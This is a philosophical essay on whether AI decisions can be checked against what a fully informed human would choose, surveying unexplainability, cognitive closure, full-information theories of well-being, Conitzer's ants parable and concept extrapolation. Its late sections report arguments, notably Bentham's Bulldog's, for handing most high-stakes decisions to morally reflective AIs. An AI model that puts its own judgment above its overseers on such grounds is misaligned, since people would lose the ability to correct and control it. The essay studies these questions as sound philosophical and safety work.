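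Unlimited time means little without notes. A brain that can store b bits has at most 2^b possible states. If it works deterministically and receives no new input, it must return to an earlier state within 2^b steps, and from then on it repeats the same loop. For any realistic b this would take unimaginably long, but a definition based on arbitrarily long deliberation has to allow for it. With a notebook that never fills up, the person and her notes together can keep reaching new states.

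Calculating an interaction may not be the same as grasping it. The person with the pencil knows that the final number is positive and exactly what that means, but she may still be unable to see the whole pattern at once. The number is enough for a decision about crops. Bostrom's problems with no separately checkable steps would be harder, because she would have no equivalent of the subtractions. It is an open question whether many important choices are like that, and the fact that unaided minds struggle with five-way interactions doesn't settle it.

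### Explanations that nobody could follow

An AI could try to help by explaining its choice. But in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that for some decisions an AI can't give any explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He adds that some decisions have accurate explanations that no human could completely understand.

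His example is an AI that approves or refuses a loan based on a hundred facts about the applicant. If it reports all hundred, along with the weights of its neural network, the applicant learns almost nothing. If it mentions only the two most important, she can follow the explanation, but it is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

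Yampolskiy compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing information, to show that the problem is general. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can give every string of length N its own shorter version. If a string encodes a decision together with the data and the model behind it, some decisions will have no complete description shorter than the original. The AI could make only decisions it can explain briefly, but it would then sometimes have to pass over the best one.

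The counting is correct, but it shows only that some explanations must be long, and an idealised deliberator has time for long explanations. A decision that depends on a billion weights would be another long-chain case for her. Yampolskiy nearly concedes this. He compares people to simple computing machines that can't recognise the patterns more powerful machines can, then grants that, with infinite time, humans would in theory belong to the more powerful class. His argument is a bigger problem for real overseers, whose time is limited, than for the ideal they are trying to approximate.

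Yampolskiy also demands complete accuracy, which most decisions don't require. If the AI could show that no change in the other 98 facts would have altered the outcome, the applicant would lose little by ignoring them. But under Google DeepMind's definition of amplified oversight, a person must understand all of the AI's reasons. Read literally, that is close to Yampolskiy's 100%. Anyone reading it more loosely would have to specify which reasons the person can safely ignore.

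Two of Yampolskiy's other arguments concern the concepts themselves. One is an analogy with children, whom adults tell that storks bring babies because the real account would be too hard. Yampolskiy thinks the gap between a superintelligence and the smartest human may be larger, and he predicts a barrier at concepts that would need an IQ above about 250, since nobody has tested that high. But an IQ score compares people with each other, so it can't be used to work out which concepts lie beyond the highest scorer. Children also grow up, so they are a weaker example of a permanent limit than dogs are. The other argument uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that some true statements about numbers have no proof within a given formal system. Yampolskiy maps decisions to such statements and explanations to proofs, but he admits that the mapping need not preserve what the decisions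 are about. The argument also gives no reason to think that an AI working within the same system would be better off than a human.

### Truths for which humans can't form the concepts

The philosopher Colin McGinn offers a much more direct argument for a concept limit. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of that property. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are no less real for that. McGinn thinks human minds are closed to whatever explains how the brain produces consciousness. His argument has roughly these steps:

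1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains consciousness. The alternatives are that the link is a miracle or a brute fact, and he finds neither credible.
2. People could come to grasp P in only two ways, by examining their own consciousness or by studying the brain.
3. Introspection does not reveal P. It acquaints us with experiences, but not with how they depend on the brain, and analysing our concepts of experience does no better.
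4. Perceiving the brain does not reveal P either. The senses present things as laid out in space, and no spatial property of the brain would make it intelligible that the brain is conscious.
5. Nor can people infer P from what they perceive. Theoretical concepts extend what we observe, as when we conceive of molecules by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. To explain physical observations, we only ever need more physical concepts.
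6. Human minds are therefore closed to P.

If the argument works, neither more time nor more intelligence of the same kind would help. McGinn says that our descendants would still fail, however large their frontal lobes, so long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. He distinguishes relative closure, where some other kind of mind could solve the problem, from absolute closure, where no possible mind could. He leaves open which applies to consciousness. Only relative closure matters for an AI's choices, because an AI can't have reasons that use a concept no mind could form.

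The fifth step seems the weakest. McGinn considers perception and introspection separately, but scientists can study the correlations between brain states and reported experiences. To explain those correlations, they might well need a concept that they would not have needed to explain the evidence from either source alone. McGinn allows, in answer to another objection, that people can recognise intelligible connections between things they know through different faculties, so it isn't obvious why they couldn't use both faculties to form a concept. He also concedes that our mathematical concepts don't seem to come from perception or introspection. Humans therefore have at least one way of forming concepts that his argument does not cover, though he thinks a mind would have to be very different from ours to understand consciousness in that way.

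Earlier claims of this kind also have a poor record. McGinn mentions that the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought the true science of matter was permanently beyond us, and that Locke now appears to have been wrong. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, argues that the thesis fits badly with intellectual history and rests on naive empiricism. He regards it as an intuition rather than an argument, and says that McGinn acknowledges this. That seems a little harsh, since the steps above can be examined one at a time, but steps 4 and 5 do rely heavily on McGinn's sense that nothing we could imagine finding in the brain would remove the mystery.

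These objections are weaker against a narrower claim McGinn makes, that a mind can form concepts only of the kinds of experience it has itself. A person born blind can't grasp what it is like to see red, and humans can't grasp what echolocation is like for a bat. This claim doesn't show that we will never explain human consciousness, but it closely fits the missing-concept case, because the two societies of artificial minds differ mainly in a quality of those minds' existence. If it is a quality of experience that no human has, an unaltered deliberator may be unable to form the concept at all. McGinn notes that such properties are simple, so she can't learn the concept one piece at a time.

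The extended thinking that Vlerick and Boudry describe would help her somewhat. A person with amusia can read a score, measure the frequencies of the notes and reliably tell whether two tunes are the same, even though she never hears them as tunes. The deliberator could likewise use instruments to detect when the artificial minds are in the unfamiliar state, and the minds could tell her whether they seek it or avoid it. That is enough if nothing else about the state matters to the choice. But if the state's value depends on what it is like, she may have complete records of it and still not grasp what she is supposed to value. Other people can't give her that understanding, because they lack the experience too.

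McGinn uses experiences like the bat's as counterexamples to the idea that a rational mind that can grasp any concept at all can grasp every concept. A defender of Deutsch can answer that knowing what an experience is like differs from explaining it, and that humans might explain everything about bats without sharing their experience. This is a reasonable defence of Deutsch's claim about explanation, but it gives up the part that would have helped here, because a universal explainer might still not know what she was choosing between. A deliberator who can alter her own mind could, like Vinge's rewired dog, keep altering it until she had the experience, and then judge it.

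An unaltered deliberator might notice that something is missing. McGinn describes a mind that can form concepts only by copying what it perceives. It could never think of atoms, but it might still be puzzled by the behaviour of visible objects and realise that something needed explaining. A deliberator in that position could rightly settle on "undecided". The danger is greater when familiar concepts seem to cover the choice completely, because then nothing would prompt her to doubt her verdict.

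### Ideas that nobody would hit upon

The discovery limit could stop someone who has the necessary concepts and capacity. Bostrom suggests that an office full of literary hacks could not write a novel equal to *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone, although many people can appreciate it. Adding more people would presumably help if it made finding a writer of Proust's ability more likely. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times Earth's population, where 700,000 geniuses of Newton's calibre would be alive at once if one person in ten billion is such a genius.

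Readers in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* disagreed about how much large numbers of researchers achieve. One said he had counted major advances using four different lists, and that advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the organisation of science, which he said can absorb only so many discoveries however many people work on them. Others thought earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A researcher who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, recalled that many people could do the first experiments, while later ones required extremely clean stacks of several materials with wires in exact positions. On either account progress slows, but neither gives a reason to think it stops, and a deliberator with unlimited time can tolerate slow progress.

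She can also write out every possible page of text in order and read each one, which the office of hacks can't do in practice. With 30 symbols and 1,000 characters to a page, there are about 10^1477 different pages, and somewhere among them is a clear statement of any idea that fits on one page. Longer ideas take longer, but she will reach each of them eventually. Any literate adult could begin this search, though a dog never could. The discovery limit therefore disappears if she can recognise the right idea when she reads it. But she will also read every persuasive falsehood of the same length, including many that look better than the truth, so her verdict would depend on whether she could tell them from the truth.

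## The view that there may be no fact about what an informed human would choose

There may be no fact about what an informed human would choose, which would be a more basic problem than a person lacking a concept or never thinking of the right idea. The philosopher W. V. Quine considered what would have followed if the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots. Bizet might have been Italian, or Verdi might have been French. No historical evidence could settle which, because these are equally good ways to make them compatriots.

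"What would she choose if she were fully informed?" may be a question of that kind. There are many ways to inform a person, and the question has no answer until someone picks one. The way she becomes informed is part of the starting point s, so if two equally good ways lead to different settled verdicts, V(∞, s) varies with s and condition 3 fails. In that case, even an AI that knew everything about her could not know what she would choose, because there would be no fact about it.

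### Railton's informed adviser

Philosophers met this problem in a debate about well-being. People often want things that are bad for them because they are missing a fact. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty person who would stop wanting the liquid in a glass if they learned it was poison. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. Philosophers who hold a full-information account therefore define a person's good as what she would want for herself if she were fully informed.

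Peter Railton proposed the best-known version in 1986. Shemmer (2011) states it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* as the claim that something is good for a person if and only if her fully informed self, contemplating her actual situation, would want her to want it. The informed self acts as an adviser. For example, she doesn't need a street map, because she already knows the way, but she would want her actual self to want one. The standard for AI choices has nearly the same structure, except that the informed human advises on a machine's decision instead of her own life.

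In a review of an article critical of such accounts, Norlin (1995) says roughly that the adviser must understand her situation and the various ways her life might go "both intellectually and imaginatively". In the poison example, she needs only one fact and hardly any imagination, but to compare a life as a nun with a life as a racing driver, she would have to know what each is like.

### Knowing many lives from the inside

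Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that one mind could know all this at once. The forum post *Against utilitarianism*, by the writer gwern, outlines his argument. If the adviser only reads about a life, she may miss what can be learned only by experience. So she has to live the lives herself, and Sobel considers two ways she might do it.

On the serial version, she lives one life after another and remembers them all. Suppose one life is that of a contented islander who has never heard of cities, and another is that of a musician in a large city. If she has been the musician first, she can't find out what it is like to be the islander, because the islander's contentment depends on not knowing what the musician knows. Baker sums up the difficulty in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* by noting that a fully informed agent could not know what it is like to be surprised.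 The order of the lives also matters, because each order may produce a slightly different adviser, and ten lives can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

In the amnesia version, she forgets each life before she starts the next, so she experiences each one afresh. But her judgements may contradict each other, because the islander and the musician each judge by what they care about at the time. To compare the two lives, she has to recover both sets of memories. That makes her a third person with her own outlook, and it isn't clear why that outlook should decide the matter. Sobel concludes more generally, in a passage Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations full-information accounts remove have a fundamental role in shaping how people are able to value things.

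One commenter under gwern's post found this hard to believe, because anyone can judge that a one-day life spent reading a good book is better than one spent being beaten up by angry baboons. Someone replied that anyone can also tell that some computer programs halt, although Turing proved that no general method can tell this for every program, so easy comparisons don't show that every comparison has an answer. That seems right, but it also limits what Sobel has shown, because the easy comparisons can still have answers even if some hard ones don't.

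gwern thinks Sobel's argument proves too much. It assumes that the judge must never err, and no moral system meets that condition. A utilitarian who finds a planet-destroying bomb, set to go off when a certain program halts, may be unable to work out what to do either. If the adviser may make mistakes, she can have incomplete information and sometimes contradict herself. gwern also quotes Murphy's suggestion that a theory with a more modest requirement of information might escape the objection.

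But an adviser can only make a mistake if there is a fact she can get wrong. A commenter on the post quotes an argument by the philosopher David Enoch that makes this difficult for many full-information theorists. People put fresh batteries in a watch so that it tracks the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading on the watch made it that time, any reading would be correct, and there would be no such reason to change the batteries. Similarly, someone who thinks the adviser's verdict makes a life good can't call one of her verdicts inaccurate. gwern's reply therefore suits people who believe that lives are better or worse independently of her verdict, and they have less need of the adviser.

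Another commenter under the post offers a reply that anyone can use. A good account of well-being needn't rank every pair of lives, just as a good definition of baldness shouldn't classify every head as bald or not bald. If some informed versions of a person recommend life A and others recommend life B, the two lives are incomparable for her. This is probably the best answer to Sobel. It keeps the informed adviser, but accepting it means accepting that there is sometimes no fact about which option the adviser would choose.

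### How to present the facts

Even someone who needed only ordinary facts would have to receive them in some form. Richard Brandt, another defender of full-information accounts, proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant information. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, David Velleman (1988) objects that a person can represent the same facts in many ways, and that each may move her differently. Famine statistics and a film of one starving family can support the same conclusions about how many people are dying, but someone who has watched the film may care much more. Both presentations are accurate, so Brandt can't choose between them by requiring accuracy.

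One reply is to give her all the presentations and let her correct for their effects. Baker lists questions that critical self-reflection seems to involve, including whether she has imagined one situation more vividly than its rival. The reply works better when she can see that two presentations are equivalent. If she hears that an operation has a 90% survival rate, and then that 10% of patients die, she can adjust her feelings about both descriptions. It works less well when she has to decide how vividly to imagine one person's agony compared with the mild pleasure of ten thousand people, because to match the vividness to the importance of each, she would already need to know how important they are.

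A superhuman AI would make Velleman's problem worse. A person thinking about famine can compare a presentation of it with real famines. If the AI's reasons involve patterns nobody has words for, every presentation has to translate them into other terms, and a person with no access to the patterns themselves can't tell which presentation is more faithful.

### Whether the adviser is still the same person

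A fully informed version of a person may have little in common with the person she advises. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, grants the appeal of a view from which a person could see all her possible lives, but argues that the judgements of someone with that view need not have authority for her. According to Norlin's review of the article, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. An adviser who has lived thousands of lives may no longer care about the same things. Sobel suggests that the adviser might think so little of her former self's limited existence that she would wish that self dead.

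Railton's version already has a partial defence, because he asks what the adviser wants for her actual self. An adult may find a child's games boring and still want the child to enjoy them. But this defence assumes that the adviser still cares about her former self in the right way, which full information doesn't guarantee.

Rosati also argues that the account ties a person too closely to her present motives. A stingy person may have an ideal of becoming generous, but an adviser who starts from her present motives and only adds facts might recommend an effective way to stay rich. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives, so the adviser should start from them too. This reply seems good for someone whose ideals cover the case, but few people have ideals about what to become after learning to perceive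 something no human has ever perceived.

Shemmer suggests another way to keep the adviser close to the person. The adviser, who is the person's informed self, can't want the person to have a desire that would be irrational for her, and there must be a particular way the person could rationally acquire the desire. What the adviser can reliably convey therefore limits what she can reasonably recommend. This makes the recommendation much less alien. But Shemmer's condition also rules out any preference the adviser holds because of something she can't convey, and it might exclude most of what a superhuman AI knows for the same reason.

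Rosati's objection is about the verdict's authority, so on its own it doesn't show that there is no verdict. It would show this only if becoming informed changed a person so much that no informed version still counted as her, because she would then not be there to choose. If the changes are smaller, there may be too many candidates for a single answer, some keeping more of her temperament and others more of her ideals.

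### An agent who already knows what she will do

Baker argues that a perfectly rational, omniscient agent is impossible, so there can be no fact about what one would choose. Someone who is omniscient knows every future event, and her own actions are among them. Suppose she is going to choose A. His argument then runs roughly like this:

1. She is certain that she will choose A. Her evidence includes the state of her brain and the laws of nature, so her certainty doesn't depend on having thought the choice through.
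2. She can't rationally give up this certainty, because she knows that any evidence against it is misleading.
3. A perfectly rational agent can't decide on B while certain that she will choose A.
4. So she can't decide on B, and B is no longer within her power.
5. There is no point in deliberating about whether to do the only thing she can do.

The argument doesn't apply to ordinary people, because they aren't certain what they will do. A writer may know from long experience that he won't finish a paper without a deadline and still sensibly consider whether to finish it, since this time might be different. He may also know what he will do because he has just decided to do it, but that knowledge results from his deliberation and so didn't prevent it.

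The natural reply is that the fully informed person should ignore what she knows about her own choice while she deliberates. Baker answers that it makes sense to ignore information only if it might lead one away from the right answer. An archer may aim to one side to allow for the wind, but not if the bull's-eye is defined as wherever a perfectly straight shot would land. If an option is right because the fully informed person would choose it, there is no independent right answer that the information could lead her away from.

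Another reply is to settle for a nearly perfect adviser. Baker sees at least three ways she could fall short of perfection. She could be ignorant of her own future actions, lose the ability to revise her motives by reflection, or deliberate despite what she knows and accept some incoherence. These three agents may give different advice, and he sees no principled way to rank their defects. Even ignorance, which sounds the least serious, can leave her with no advice to give. Baker imagines a case in which someone can defeat an army of demons only by drinking a potion that makes the drinker ideal. An adviser who doesn't know what she would do as an ideal agent doesn't know whether the drinker would fight the demons or join them.

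Baker argues against the ambitious theory that an ideal agent's choices explain every reason anyone has to do anything. He leaves open whether his argument also affects narrower accounts such as Railton's, and he thinks their defenders might justify ignoring some information. The standard for AI choices is narrower still, because the human needs to know only what bears on the choice, which normally doesn't include her own future verdict.

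There is an exception if the AI chose A because it predicted that she would endorse A. She is supposed to understand all of the AI's reasons, and her own endorsement is now one of them. If the prediction is certain, she is in the same position as Baker's omniscient agent. The easiest solution is to leave the prediction out of what she learns. The prediction is only about what somebody will say about A, which is not a reason in favour of A, and the AI must have based it on other considerations that she can assess. Baker's argument therefore seems a much weaker objection to AI oversight than to the philosophy he wrote it against, although the potion case would be a real problem if the AI were choosing whether to enhance its own overseer.

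### What ants would want

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer applies the doubt to AI in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could dream of, so he imagines humans who serve ants, and tells their story through seven short memoirs by the servants. He assumes that the humans obey, and asks whether any set of instructions would be good for the ants by the ants' own concepts. He rules out changing the ants' brains ("no cyborgs and no biohacking"), so his argument concerns an unaltered deliberator.

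In memoir 1, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. They have never studied the world, so when a disease kills most of the ants, they don't know what to do. In memoir 2, the humans have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the ants to spear the anteaters at the last moment. The ants could not have foreseen this or understood it afterwards. Conitzer contrasts this with the usual stories about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, where people can at least see what they should have expected.

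The next memoirs restrict the humans in different ways, and in memoirs 3 to 5 a fungus strikes the colonies. In memoir 3, the humans may study in their spare time, and they identify the fungus, but they still act only in the old ways. In memoir 4, they may inform the ants but not intervene, like an AI that only answers questions. They can tell the ants where food is, but they can't explain infection. In memoir 5, they may act on their theories if the ants could recognise the action. They can steer an infected ant away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal. In memoir 6, the humans may do anything that leaves the Ant Hill unchanged. Their laboratories spread across Mars and then the galaxy to protect the ants, who remain on Earth and don't know what a planet is. Perhaps the ants would have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills, but the rule forbids it.

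In memoir 7, the humans try to do what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The narrator is a junior engineer who helps accelerate ants to nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop quickly. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that the ants would probably want this. It gave up asking them long ago and now interprets their behaviour and the little communication it can establish. Its members disagree about how to interpret this evidence, and the engineer hasn't had time to study all their theories of ant preferences. The Council has moved on to what ants would want in cases like Schrödinger's cat.

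Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is "even meaningful", because an ant that could comprehend such options would have to be different from real ants. The Council could decide to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain. But that would mainly reflect its own view of what is good for ants, and people usually want an aligned AI to act on human wishes instead of its own view of what is good for them. The Council's question has the same problem as the one about Bizet and Verdi. The ant could gain a faculty for physics and keep all its old drives, or its drives could grow along with its understanding, and nothing in a real ant determines which version is correct.

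The memoirs also give some evidence for a more hopeful view. Readers can see without a council's help that the fungus harms the ants by destroying their colonies. An ant doesn't need any very particular kind of understanding to prefer a living colony to a dead one, so nearly any informed version of an ant would presumably want the antifungal. Such a fact looks much less likely for the question about relativistic travel, because ants have no drive that clearly bears on it. It seems there could be a fact about what an informed ant would want in the first case but not the second, even though real ants understand neither.

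### When the comparison with ants fails

Conitzer considers what AI might be like if it doesn't surpass people as far as people surpass ants. He thinks many researchers have this more modest kind of AI in mind. In the possibility he calls "not much further to go", AI becomes more intelligent than people in every field, but only by a limited amount. It might understand every topic at a level that a very talented person could just barely reach in one topic after a lifetime of study, or that a few generations could reach by working together. People could then contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help.

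He gives two reasons someone might believe this. The first is that human intelligence might already be close to a local maximum, which he finds implausible because humans appeared so recently. The second is that language and culture might let people understand more and more without any change to their brains. He finds this more plausible, but it requires that nothing significant is permanently beyond human understanding, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He mentions quantum physics, which people still don't grasp intuitively a century after its development. This is fairly weak evidence about choices, because engineers who lack that intuitive grasp can still choose between two transistor designs.

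In other scenarios, an AI could be dangerous without understanding anything that people can't. It might be especially capable in a few areas, such as engineering an organism, or imitate people very well at great speed while understanding little. What an informed human would choose is then a fairly ordinary question. An AI that is not superintelligent might also build one that is. Conitzer expects the first AI to know about as little as people do about how things look to its successor, so it could give only limited help. An AI might also surpass people intellectually but not know what it is like to be human, just as a colour scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room doesn't know what it is like to see red. He says the comparison with ants is especially strained in this case, because humans have experiences.

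People also differ from ants in ways that matter for memoir 7. A sailor in 1600 could have learned in an afternoon that aboard a fast enough ship he would age more slowly than his family. He would have understood enough to say whether he wanted to go, even without understanding relativity. People also have wishes about their own wishes. A person can say whose advice she would trust on matters beyond her, or ask others to leave her as she is. Ants can't do this, so the Council can judge only by their behaviour. Christiano's delegation scheme depends on this human ability, although an AI using it would learn whom a person would put in charge, not what she would choose.

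### The two societies of artificial minds

Doubts about whether there is a verdict have little force in the long-chain case. There is a fact about what the person would find, even though she may need 83 years to find it, because an argument of ten million steps is either valid or invalid and every error-free way of checking it gives the same result.

In the missing-concept case, by contrast, an unaltered deliberator would have to rely on comparisons to judge the unfamiliar quality that separates the two societies. Someone might tell her that merging with another mind is like a long marriage, or like dying while a relative inherits your diary, and both comparisons could be fair in some respects. This is Velleman's problem, and she can't solve it by examining the quality itself.

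A self-altering deliberator could give herself the quality while keeping her fear of death, or in a way that happened to weaken it, and her opinion of merging would probably depend on which she did. If she joined each society in turn, she would face Sobel's problem in an extreme form, because once she had merged with a thousand other minds, there might be no separate person left to come back and report. She can't use her present values to choose among these routes, because she formed them in a life where the question never came up.

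An informed person's preference might also depend on which option she chooses. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries, and will prefer being married if he doesn't. Even if he knows this in advance, he has no stable preference to guide his choice. Similarly, suppose an AI is choosing between two societies for people to live alongside, and people would come to prefer whichever one it didn't choose. The AI could predict their reactions perfectly and still have no stable preference to follow.

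The verdict may still exist, because every reasonable way of informing her might lead to the same choice. Joe Carlsmith raises a similar worry about idealised values in general. How far human reflection varies is partly an empirical question, but anyone who uses the standard in a case like this is assuming that the imagined versions of her would agree, and it is hard to see what evidence could support that assumption.

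### Verdicts that only rule options out

An AI may not need a complete verdict. The comment about incomparable lives suggests a weaker standard, on which an option is out if every reasonable informed version of the person prefers some particular alternative to it. Suppose three versions rank four options, from best to worst, as follows:

- A, B, C, D
- B, A, C, D
- A, C, B, D

All three prefer A to C and A to D, so C and D are ruled out. They disagree about A and B, so both remain, and there is no fact about which she would choose. If one of the societies of artificial minds would be full of agony and its members would beg to be switched off, probably every version of her would reject it, whatever she thought of the quality with no name.

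This gives up much less than it seems to, because the worst mistakes are the ones people most want an AI to avoid. But the result depends heavily on which versions count as reasonable. If a fourth version ranks D first, the test no longer excludes D. The test excludes fewer options as more versions are counted, and with enough variety it would exclude none. Counting only versions who agree would restore a single verdict, but it would mean selecting them for their opinions.

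An AI that treats the remaining options as equally acceptable can also go wrong over several decisions. Suppose A⁻ is the same as A except slightly worse in a way that every version recognises. The versions may disagree about A and B, and also about B and A⁻. An AI could then swap A for B, and later B for A⁻. Neither swap is opposed by every version, but every version thinks A⁻ is worse than A. The AI can avoid this if it remembers what it has given up and refuses any swap for something clearly worse than an earlier option. It still needs another way to choose between A and B, such as tossing a coin or asking the actual person.

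### Extending concepts to new situations

Stuart Armstrong's proposal, concept extrapolation, starts from the concepts people already have. When someone's model of the world changes, a concept they used to state their goals may stop making sense, and they need a sensible way to carry it over to the new model. Physicists carried mass and energy over to relativity in this way. In the 2022 AXRP interview, Armstrong says that some concepts have only one real successor, but others have several. The old notion of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot or cold people feel. The ancient Greek element of air has no real successor in modern physics, although some predictions made with the old elements still hold, such as that a rock thrown into a pond will sink.

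Armstrong's team began with image tasks. In one, an AI learns from images of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, and of unsmiling people with the word "sad". It can fit the training images perfectly using either the faces or the words. When it meets a smiling face marked "sad", it should detect that the face and the word no longer match, and produce more than one candidate for what its goal might have been. In principle there are hundreds of candidates, since any curve of a letter could be the feature that matters. Armstrong found that the unlabelled images narrow these down, because they show which features actually occur without each other. This result is useful, but people already know that smiles matter more than captions, so it isn't strong evidence that the method would work where nobody has a view about which feature matters.

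Armstrong also has a moral example. The American Declaration of Independence says that all men are created equal, though the men who wrote it did not mean that women should vote. Armstrong thinks the principle nevertheless extends fairly directly to votes for women, but he does not claim that this is the only correct extension. He thinks human value has no true essence to discover, and that if people rebuilt the idea of equality from their raw feelings about fairness, they might reach a different result. So he accepts much of what Sobel and Conitzer suspect, and aims for one of the adequate extensions, meaning those that people could survive and live well under.

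When several extensions seem acceptable, Armstrong suggests being conservative across them. One way is to maximise the sum of the logarithms of how well each one does. Suppose an AI has one unit of resources and gives a share x to what one extension values and 1 − x to what another values. If it adds the two shares, the total is 1 whatever x is, so it has no reason to avoid neglecting one of them completely. The sum log x + log(1 − x) is highest at x = ½ and falls without limit as either share approaches zero, so the AI always provides something for both. Armstrong points out that most people can't say how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but almost none of their possible answers lead to a world without art or a world without people.

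In the missing-concept case, this would help with the parts of the choice that touch on familiar concerns, such as death. When two minds merge and keep all their memories, nobody has died if death means the loss of someone's memories and projects, but somebody has if it means that there is one fewer separate subject. A conservative AI could favour a society in which minds merge only by consent and keep copies from which they can separate again, since that does reasonably well on both meanings. It wouldn't have to find out which meaning an informed human would choose.

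The quality with no name is a harder case. Armstrong's interviewer asked about someone who wants a high bank balance until a certain date and a low one afterwards. Armstrong replied that such a reversal should leave some trace in what the person says or does, and that an AI may ignore the possibility if it doesn't. This is sensible for bank balances, where people have left plenty of traces, but nobody has ever sought or avoided the unfamiliar quality. One extension of human values might therefore treat it as a kind of joy and another as a kind of suffering. Armstrong admits that his conservative method doesn't really work when two extensions are opposed, because more of what is good under one is worse under the other. An AI in that position could still rule out some versions of both societies on familiar grounds, and if it didn't have to choose, it could decline to create either.

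## Standards that do not depend on the human verdict

Suppose an AI designs a treatment for a common cancer. The treatment uses sixty compounds in doses that change every hour, and no human can understand why it works. It also leaves survivors permanently in a state of mind that nobody has experienced before. Under the standard of idealised deliberation, the AI should offer the treatment if a fully informed person would choose it. But a person whose mind has not been altered may be unable to grasp the new state, and there may be no fact about what she would choose.

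Some people who doubt that we can rely so heavily on her verdict would let a more capable mind decide whether the treatment is good. Others would leave the decision to actual doctors and patients, and ask much less of the AI.

### Asking the AI to do what is morally right

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a proposal he calls "moral rightness", which gives an AI the goal of doing what is morally right and relies on its greater intelligence to work out what that is. Nobody has to choose a moral theory beforehand, which is an advantage because no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Cat-burning was a popular entertainment in sixteenth-century Paris, and people today probably have serious moral blind spots too. An AI built on their present convictions could make those blind spots permanent.

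Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, had already given the main reason to expect an AI to do better. He says a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". But if moral insight also depends on, say, having suffered, greater intelligence might not be enough.

Bostrom compares building an AI to do what is morally right with building it to follow coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI does roughly what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. Its designers have to decide whose wishes count, how much agreement is enough, and in what surroundings the imagined people grow wiser. An AI that aims at moral rightness needs none of these decisions, and it would do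 the right thing even if everyone's idealised wishes turned out to be cruel. Of the four conditions on a deliberator's verdict, the moral rightness proposal keeps only the last, that the answer is right.

The phrase "morally right" is hard to define, but Bostrom doesn't think this counts heavily against the proposal. The terms in Yudkowsky's version are hard to define too, and an AI with a good command of language might work out what people mean by either. He worries more that the right action could be terrible for humans. If an action is right only when it produces the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might convert all the matter it can reach into computers that run pleasant experiences. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die.

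A softer version of the proposal has the AI do whatever humanity's extrapolated volition prefers among the morally permissible actions. That leaves people many options if morality consists of a few basic constraints, but almost none if only the best action is permissible. Bostrom would be inclined to set aside the Milky Way for humans and use the other hundred billion or so galaxies to produce pleasure. This would give up only about one part in 10^11 of the possible good, and he thinks someone could choose it while still placing great weight on morality.

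In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Haggstrom (2014) disagrees. He thinks the other galaxies are irrelevant because the choice affects only the Milky Way. Perhaps 10^24 beings would thrive in the preserve, but 10^45 even happier ones could have lived there instead, so 10^21 are lost for every one that exists. He compares Bostrom's use of the fraction to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Haggstrom shares the preference for the preserve and objects only to calling it consistent with taking morality very seriously. He seems right if the theory about pleasure is true. But someone confident that the preserve is acceptable could treat that confidence as evidence against the theory.

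### Handing over to AIs that reflect

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a more detailed case for letting AIs decide. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the piece as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He thinks AIs that change their values in response to good moral arguments should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. They might gain this role gradually, for instance by receiving political rights and coming to outnumber human voters.

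In his argument from virtue, people have limited compassion and honour because they evolved through a process with no moral aim. Developers can aim at these traits directly, so he sees no obvious limit on how virtuous an AI could be. He thinks AI models are already friendlier and more reflective than people. That is rather weak evidence, because a model can be friendly in conversation and still behave badly once it has power. But before any handover, he wants strong evidence that the AIs aren't hiding other motives, and a record of good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company.

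The argument from ability is that future choices will be too hard and too fast for people. Bentham's Bulldog mentions dividing the resources of space and preventing small groups from threatening a whole civilisation. He also thinks apparently technical disagreements in ethics could cost most of the value of the future. Totalism, for example, says that the value of a population is its total welfare. Critical-level theories count a life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some level. Suppose that level is 5, and compare two worlds:

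- World X has 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 2. Totalism gives it 2,000, but the critical-level theory gives it 1,000 × (2 − 5) = −3,000.
- World Y has 100 people, each with a welfare of 15. Totalism gives it 1,500, and the critical-level theory gives it 100 × (15 − 5) = 1,000.

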